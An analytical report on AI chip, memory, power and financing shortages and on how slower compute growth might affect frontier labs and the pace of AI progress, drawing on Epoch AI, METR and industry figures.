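Chip packaging capacity is catching up with demand. The research firm TrendForce expected the packaging shortfall at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, to narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year, according to TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026).

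The memory shortage looks worse. Micron, one of the main manufacturers, had sold all its HBM for 2026 by June, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026). In September, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, predicted that the shortage would worsen in 2027, according to La Opinión's *La inteligencia artificial se quedó sin fábrica* (2026). Forecasts of when supply will return to normal range from 2027 to 2030.

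Higher memory prices also make spending a poor measure of construction. Memory accounts for about 30% of the big technology companies' capital spending, according to *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, 2ooks' notes on an interview with Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis. At that share, the four largest spenders would spend about $220 billion on memory in 2026. If memory prices rose by half, the same equipment would cost about $110 billion more, and total spending would rise 15% without adding any chips.

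Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, listed higher memory and storage costs among the reasons the company's spending will speed up in the first half of 2027, according to UDN's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026).

Chip rents also suggest a memory shortage. Between January and October 2026, rents rose 35% for Nvidia's H100 and 160% for its H200, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The two chips have the same processor and a similar maximum power draw, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. A shortage of electricity alone should have raised both rents by similar amounts.

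This evidence has weaknesses, because Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and rents are hard to measure. In mid-October an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Comparing January's actual prices with October's advertised ones could therefore show a 29% increase even if rents had not changed. An error of that size could explain most of the H100's rise but not the H200's.

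### Microsoft's late deliveries

Microsoft spent $45.2 billion from July to September 2026, after telling investors to expect more than $50 billion, Martin reports. According to Mint, Hood attributed the shortfall to delays in "GPU-as-a-Service" contracts, under which specialist cloud companies supply Microsoft with chips running in their own data centres.

Accountants record a finance lease when the customer can start using the equipment. If Microsoft treats these contracts as finance leases, a supplier's delay lowers its reported spending even if Microsoft has not decided to spend less. The company cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, about the same amount as its shortfall in the quarter. It therefore did not expect its suppliers to catch up before the end of the year.

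Shares in two of the suppliers, CoreWeave and Nebius, each fell about 5% in after-hours trading on the news, UDN reports. Another supplier, IREN, has since moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualised AI cloud revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). It took in $200 million in its latest quarter, about a fifth of the target rate.

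Microsoft had plenty of cash and its cloud sales were accelerating, so a lack of money or demand doesn't explain the shortfall on its side. The cause is less clear for its suppliers. Mint mentions electricity shortages and local opposition as possibilities. Late chips or expensive loans could have had the same effect, though CoreWeave raised the lower end of its spending forecast in November.

Microsoft was also still opening its own sites, adding 24 data centres in the quarter after 31 in the quarter before. The cut is good evidence that finished computing capacity was late, but weak evidence for any one cause.

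### Are chips waiting for somewhere to go?

If power or buildings were the main limit, chips should be piling up in warehouses, as several analysts have warned. Morgan Stanley sees a gap between the chips manufacturers sell and the power available to run them, and expects smaller suppliers to suffer more than Nvidia or Broadcom, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. Chris Bryant of Bloomberg thinks AI companies could end up with "too many chips and not enough operable server farms", as quoted in The Week's *Data centers*.

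Bryant reasons that first-time developers, who are responsible for almost half of the American data centres in the pipeline, may be unable to deliver what they have promised. Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned capacity may open in the near term. Developers also report shortages of construction workers and the familiar delays in getting turbines, permits and grid connections.

None of these warnings includes a count of idle chips. Asa Fitch of The Wall Street Journal finds it odd that chip makers have not raised the alarm and suggests they may not know how much is being built or standing idle.

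Rents for old chips are some evidence against a large stockpile of new ones. Nvidia's A100 is six years old, yet it costs more to rent than it did in January. If chips' energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, a new chip does about 7.5 times as much calculation per unit of electricity as an A100. An owner with a fixed power supply and a warehouse of new chips would have a strong reason to replace its A100s. Rising A100 rents suggest that many owners cannot get enough new chips, or cannot easily fit them into older halls built for less power and cooling per rack.

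Which shortage holds back a site depends on when the site is due to open. A site opening in the next year usually has its power supply settled, but late construction or scarce memory can still delay it. A builder starting from empty land now can order chips later but may wait two years or more for generators, transformers or a grid connection. For new projects in the United States, power is still the most likely limit.

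### How one shortage causes another

Delay makes a project more expensive even if the builder doesn't pay more for power. A six-month delay costs about $410 million in interest on the building loans for a one-gigawatt site, which total about $10.6 billion at 7.75%. If the chips have already arrived, interest on $34.5 billion at about 6% adds another $1 billion or so. Together, these interest charges equal about two years of the site's electricity bills, not counting lost rent.

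Brill reports that bond investors increasingly prefer completed projects to sites under construction, and want borrowers to repay faster. That favours developers who already have a site with power and permits, such as the developers of Anthropic's data centres.

A small developer may need power to get a loan and a loan to order power equipment. OnePWR, for example, could not finance the gas generators that Anthropic later took over. If lenders now turn away many such developers, the result could look like a power shortage in 2028, when their generators and transformers would have arrived.

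Power problems can also make lenders more cautious. The Week reports that New Mexico regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Oracle's Jupiter campus before Oracle gave the notice that made lenders warier of other sites.

A chip shortage can also hide a power shortage. If memory supply improved suddenly in 2027, builders would receive more chips than they had planned for, and the shortage of power and finished data halls would become the main problem again.

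### What could be scarce by 2028

Patel expects the main shortage to move back along the supply chain. In his account, chip packaging was the limit in 2023, power and data centres in 2024 and 2025, and processors and memory from 2026. He expects the limit between 2028 and 2030 to be the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines.

ASML produces about 70 of these machines a year and may reach 100 by 2030. According to the 2ooks notes, it takes about 3.5 of them to make the chips for one gigawatt of AI computing. The roughly 700 machines in use by 2030 could therefore support at most 200 GW a year if they made nothing else. If AI chip designers had the same 12% share of advanced processor manufacturing as in 2025, the limit would be 24 GW a year.

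To grow beyond that, AI companies would have to take much more factory time from phones and computers. Epoch AI also expects advanced processor manufacturing to become a more serious limit over the next few years. Nvidia is better placed than its rivals because it has reserved more than 70% of TSMC's capacity on one of its most advanced processes by 2027.

Brill thinks borrowing needs could start to fall in 2028, so lending is most likely to limit construction in 2027, when the cash deficit peaks. The power shortage is harder to predict. More generators should arrive by 2028, but most gas turbines ordered today will not, and Texas, where many developers have gone to get connected faster, expects its shortfall in the summer of that year.

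### China, the Gulf and Europe

Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), and American projects are faster than those in most other countries. American shortages therefore have the largest effect on the world total, though other regions have different problems.

**China** has plenty of new electricity but not enough advanced chips. It added 434 GW of wind and solar capacity in 2025, according to *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, a Tech Trenches blog post that argues cheap power makes up for weaker chips. Wind and solar usually produce much less than their full capacity, but even a tenth of 434 GW is more than the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimated for all AI worldwide at the end of 2025.

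Cheap power lets a Chinese company run less efficient chips, but it does not help its factories make more of them. The United States has roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China, according to Dan Wang's *America and China* in Freedom Frequency. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. The shortage is partly by choice, as Chinese buyers have turned down discounted American chips in favour of slower domestic ones, according to Tech Trenches.

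The Gulf states offer foreign developers energy and capital, the two inputs American builders worry about most. But they depend on chips designed abroad, mainly by American companies whose exports the US government controls. They could relieve the American power shortage only to the extent that the government allows those exports and labs are willing to use the chips in the Gulf.

**Europe** has built much less. Its major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Local opposition can delay projects there too. Google had to halt work on two data centres in Finland after an outcry led to an environmental review. The test is harder to apply in Europe because a region with few large projects may lack customers and investors as much as power or permits.

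## Would a slowdown in spending slow frontier AI?

If the hyperscalers stopped increasing their spending, because of a shortage or because investors objected, frontier labs would probably see little effect for about a year and a much larger one after that. A fixed budget still buys more compute each year because chips improve, and the labs could keep increasing their compute for a while by taking chips from other users. Once they could take no more, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total.

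The effect of this on progress in the models themselves is harder to estimate. Perhaps half of recent progress has come from better methods rather than more compute, and researchers disagree about how much compute it takes to find those methods.

Spending, the world's compute and the labs' compute have grown at quite different rates, according to Epoch AI:

| What is growing | Growth a year |
|---|---|
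| Hyperscalers' capital spending | about 1.7 times |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | about 2.5 times |
| The world's total AI compute (2025) | about 3 times |
| OpenAI's compute (2023–2025) | about 4 times |

Compute grows faster than spending partly because AI chips provide about 30% more compute per dollar each year. A 70% increase in spending therefore buys about 2.2 times as much new compute as the year before (1.7 × 1.3). Spending and new compute match only loosely in any single year because some of the money goes to upkeep or future capacity, such as leases and power contracts, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

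### What a fixed budget still buys

Suppose the world's compute tripled over the last year, from 1 unit to 3, so buyers added 2 units. Suppose also that from now on they spend the same amount every year, each dollar buys 30% more compute than it did the year before, and every old chip stays in use.

| Year | Compute bought | Total compute | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of rising spending | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 times |
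| First flat year | 2.6 | 5.6 | 1.9 times |
| Second flat year | 3.4 | 9.0 | 1.6 times |
| Third flat year | 4.4 | 13.4 | 1.5 times |

After three years of flat spending, the world would still have more than four times as much compute as at the start. Had the total kept tripling each year, it would have reached 81 units, six times the total under flat spending. If spending stayed flat, growth would keep slowing towards 1.3 times a year, the rate at which the chips improve.

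Retiring old chips makes a moderate difference. If owners scrapped all 3 of the original units by the end of the third flat year, they would still have 10.4 units. Higher prices would slow growth sooner. A 50% rise in memory prices adds about 15% to equipment costs, which would cut the first year's gain in value for money from 30% to 13% and leave 5.3 units instead of 5.6.

The world's compute would keep growing at first even after a deep cut in spending. If buyers halved their spending in one year, they would still add 1.3 units, and the total would grow by 43%. American telecoms companies took three years to halve their spending after 2000.

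These totals may understate what new chips can do for AI agents, which work through long tasks and need a lot of fast memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary compute grew 2.6-fold. The agent figure comes from a new index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. If that gap persisted, a fixed budget would buy much more agent work than the example suggests.

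### How much room do the labs have?

Frontier labs use less than half of the world's AI compute. The estimates below are for the end of 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. The DeepMind range comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

| User | Compute |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1–2.5 |
| Anthropic | at least 1, probably |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 |
| Meta's frontier lab | probably less than OpenAI |
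| All chips in operation worldwide | about 16 |

OpenAI's figure is the most certain because the company disclosed that it rented 1.9 GW of data centre capacity. Epoch AI converted that capacity into a number of chips, and got a similar number from the $16 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year. The world total is less certain. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but if buyers took six months to install them instead of three, only about 12 million were running.

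Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the compute in operation. The rest went to, among other things, smaller AI developers, models for biology or video, and systems that choose what people see on social media.

Epoch AI illustrated how quickly the two labs could use up this room by supposing that they start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, reaching about 40% in two and a half years and 80% within five.

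Flat spending would use up the room much sooner. The table combines Epoch AI's starting share with the flat-spending example.

| Years of flat spending | World's compute | The two labs' compute if it quadruples yearly | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 20% |
| 1 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 43% |
| 2 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 107% |

The labs would need more than all the world's chips before the end of the second year. If their compute only tripled each year, they would reach that limit during the third year. Other frontier labs would compete for the same chips, so the limit would come earlier.

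Even without a slowdown in spending, growth in the labs' computing power must eventually converge with growth in the world's. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold annual growth beyond that point would require capital spending to more than double every year. If the world's whole stock of computing power had to quadruple each year and chips improved by only 30% a year, spending would have to triple annually. At that rate, it would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $9 trillion in 2029, over a quarter of American economic output today.

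The labs may not keep quadrupling their compute each year anyway. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but some of that money paid for higher rents instead of more chips. OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, and its compute would grow about 3.5-fold if chips become 40% more efficient each year.

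### Bigger projects take longer

Growth may also slow while investors are still willing to pay. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that investors won't fund a thousandfold increase in compute at once, because the returns are too uncertain. They will pay for a smaller step, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. Each step takes longer to build than the last, so investors wait longer to find out whether it paid off.

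| What a lab has to do | Investment in compute | Estimated lead time, years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million–1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

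From these estimates Epoch AI concluded that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had compute worth more than $15 billion, growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have reached a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the longer lead times moved the date to about 2035. This 67-fold increase would come five years late instead of two because the delays accumulate.

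The size of the effect was uncertain from the start. Epoch AI mostly gives a year per tenfold increase, but in one passage of its article it gives eight months and calls four months plausible. It also notes that some companies, like xAI in Memphis, build much faster than usual, and that developers can apply for permits before they have the money.

Spending has not slowed so far. OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025, which would have grown to about $29 billion a year later at the trend rate of 2.2-fold a year. OpenAI instead expected to spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown even faster, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter.

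One reason is that a lab can rent an existing site. Anthropic avoided the lead time in 2026 by renting SpaceX's Colossus 1. Labs can do this only while other companies have finished sites to spare, so the longer lead times should start to matter at about the time those sites run out. The forecast may therefore still come true, but later than predicted.

Growth at the largest single sites has already paused. Epoch AI expected no site to have much more compute than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, with the largest sites back on trend by early 2028, according to posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The pause does not necessarily slow training, since Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, as Epoch AI noted in its work with EPRI.

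Lead times would also delay the effects of a spending cut. A cut to chip orders would affect frontier labs much sooner than an equal cut to land and power projects. A company that cancels a chip order in 2027 would have fewer chips running within months, since CoreWeave had cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks by late 2025. A company that cancels a large new site would lose no computing capacity until 2029 or 2030, when the site would have opened.

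### How much progress comes from compute?

A lab can improve a model by training it with more compute, or by finding a method that gets more out of the same compute. Epoch AI and EPRI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. *Slowdown After 2028* puts growth in the raw speed of the largest training systems at about 3.55-fold a year, measured from the system of roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 to the one with 400,000–500,000 newer chips at Abilene in 2026.

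*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of the gains from better methods. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold by tracking the prices of open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

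If training compute grows 4.5-fold in a year and methods improve threefold, the combined gain is equivalent to having 13.5 times as much compute. Compute supplies about 58% of that gain, measured in doublings, and other combinations of these estimates give 50–61%. If training compute stopped growing but methods kept improving at the same rate, progress would therefore slow by a little over half.

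OpenAI's figures suggest that a lab can improve its models a great deal without much improvement in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 predicted unseen text about equally well, though they came out almost three years apart. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training stages and from teaching models to reason. But those later stages also use compute, and so does the reasoning a model does each time a customer asks a question.

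Finding better methods also takes compute, because researchers have to train many trial models to learn which ideas work. In 2025 AI's power use was split roughly equally between training, experiments and serving customers. A compute shortage would therefore slow how quickly methods improve.

### A forecast of slower compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in computing power would affect the length of tasks that AI can do. They use the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model has a one-hour horizon if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months.

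In their model, the horizon depends on A × C, where C is training compute and A is a multiplier for better methods. A increases at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. β allows for ideas becoming harder to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. As A rises, the same E produces a smaller percentage gain, so A can keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if E keeps growing. In the long run, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times that of E.

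If training and experiments both keep a constant share of a lab's compute, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of the lab's total research compute. A lab whose compute quadruples every year gets two doublings a year. If its compute only doubles every year, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of models that each come in several sizes built with the same methods. Within each family, a given percentage increase in training compute should lengthen the horizon by about the same percentage at every size. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in the 30 data points, or 95% after correcting for differences in how efficiently the models used their compute. The researchers don't consider this decisive, because the test covers only two families and the gains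 seemed to level off among the largest models.

They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. With this slowdown, AI would complete one-month tasks 50% of the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. It would reach 80% seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for the harder milestone because more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period.

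In the flat-spending example, a lab with a constant share of the world's compute would go from tripling its compute each year to multiplying it by 1.9, 1.6 and 1.5 in successive years. By the same rule, its horizon would improve at 57%, 43% and 36% of the old pace, so a doubling that had taken seven months would take about 12, 16 and 19 months. Over the three years, the horizon would grow about fivefold instead of 35-fold.

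### Has AI research loosened the link?

The evidence from 2026 does not fit this rule well. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. If the horizon's growth rate were proportional to that of compute, a lab that had been quadrupling its compute each year would have needed to increase it about 15-fold a year instead. Spending has not grown nearly that fast.

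The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have recruited stronger people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test.

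Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's tests. At the current pace, they would reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, in the autumn of 2027. If today's estimate were off by a factor of 2.3, that date would move by only about four months. Whitfill and colleagues expected a compute slowdown to push this milestone back to 2033, but a slowdown that began in 2028 would come too late to delay it.

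*METR time horizons now 10x year* gave one reason early in 2026 to expect a slowdown. Labs had been expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They could expand it very quickly while it used little of their compute, but once it used a sizable share, it could grow only about as fast as their total compute. The paper forecast that this would happen in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

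The other explanation is that AI now speeds up its own development. METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

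METR also saw no significant bottleneck, including compute, that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, so outsiders cannot check the 80%.

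Google DeepMind gave a different account of its progress. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the lab had found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The lab attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. A month later, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The October account deserves more weight because the lab based it on an internal index of capability, but the two labs may differ.

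Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR attributed too much of the speed-up to AI. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable, so a lab has good reason to buy more of them. Counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share of the speed-up below 50%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. However, Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, not its accounts.

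He uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and labour includes work done by AI. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. Halving compute slows progress by 27%, and labour would need to increase to about 1.8 times its previous level to make up for it.

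The equation gives a rough idea of whether AI could make up for flat spending. If a lab's research compute grew 1.6-fold in a year instead of fourfold, labour would have to grow an extra 2.1-fold that year to keep software progress on its old path. Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier. If they were right, AI could easily make up for the slower growth in compute. But they probably overestimate their gains, because a 12-fold gain should have made software progress nearly four times as fast even with no extra compute, and METR's best guess for the overall speed-up was only twofold.

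OpenAI's figures also suggest less capable agents than METR's tests do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a horizon of only a few hours on real work, perhaps a tenth of the longest in METR's tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that real-world horizons are shorter, and growing more slowly, than METR's chart implies. The success rate of OpenAI's agents still doubled in seven months, so the disagreement is only about how fast agents are improving.

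### Less need for compute, or more?

When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. In that sense, AI already substitutes for many chips. Part of the recent speed-up may also come from using compute more efficiently. A METR researcher writing personally as Tenobrus called this "one very large component" of the acceleration, in a comment that thezvi quotes.

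But the agents run on the same chips as the experiments. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, 62% more than in September. Over 250 working days that is $600,000 a year, or $600 million for a thousand researchers at that rate. The heaviest-using tenth used at least $23,000 a day. If every researcher used that much, a thousand of them would use almost $6 billion a year, more than a tenth of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices.

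AI research agents therefore make each chip more productive and give the labs a reason to want more of them. A lab short of compute could still improve its models faster than it did in 2024, but probably more slowly than a rival with plenty. Flat spending would then slow progress mostly relative to what the labs could have achieved by spending more. It would slow progress further if experiments need large training runs that better code cannot shorten.

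### Who would run short first?

Start-ups and smaller developers would probably run short of compute before the frontier labs. They often rent chips at the current price, without the large long-term contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, and the smaller cloud companies that serve them already have trouble borrowing. If the two labs' share of compute rose from 20% to 43% in a year of flat spending, everyone else's compute would grow only 1.3-fold, from 2.4 units to 3.2. Other frontier labs would take some of that, so many smaller users might end up with less than they have now.

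Customers would be affected next. A lab that runs short can limit how much its subscribers use, raise prices or close a product, as OpenAI did with its video service. Serving customers took only about a quarter of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, so the company could instead cut research to protect its service. But most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old, and a lab that fell behind on new models might soon lose those customers anyway.

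How a slowdown affected each lab would depend mostly on its cause. If lenders and shareholders became cautious, OpenAI would suffer first, because it spends far more cash than it earns. If chips or power ran short while money stayed available, labs with signed contracts and finished sites would gain an advantage over the rest.

Google DeepMind has a reserve of compute that independent labs lack. Its parent, Alphabet, owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and roughly half of that served Google's cloud business. Alphabet could give DeepMind more chips without buying any, but it would have to take them from paying cloud customers, and Anthropic is one of the largest of those.
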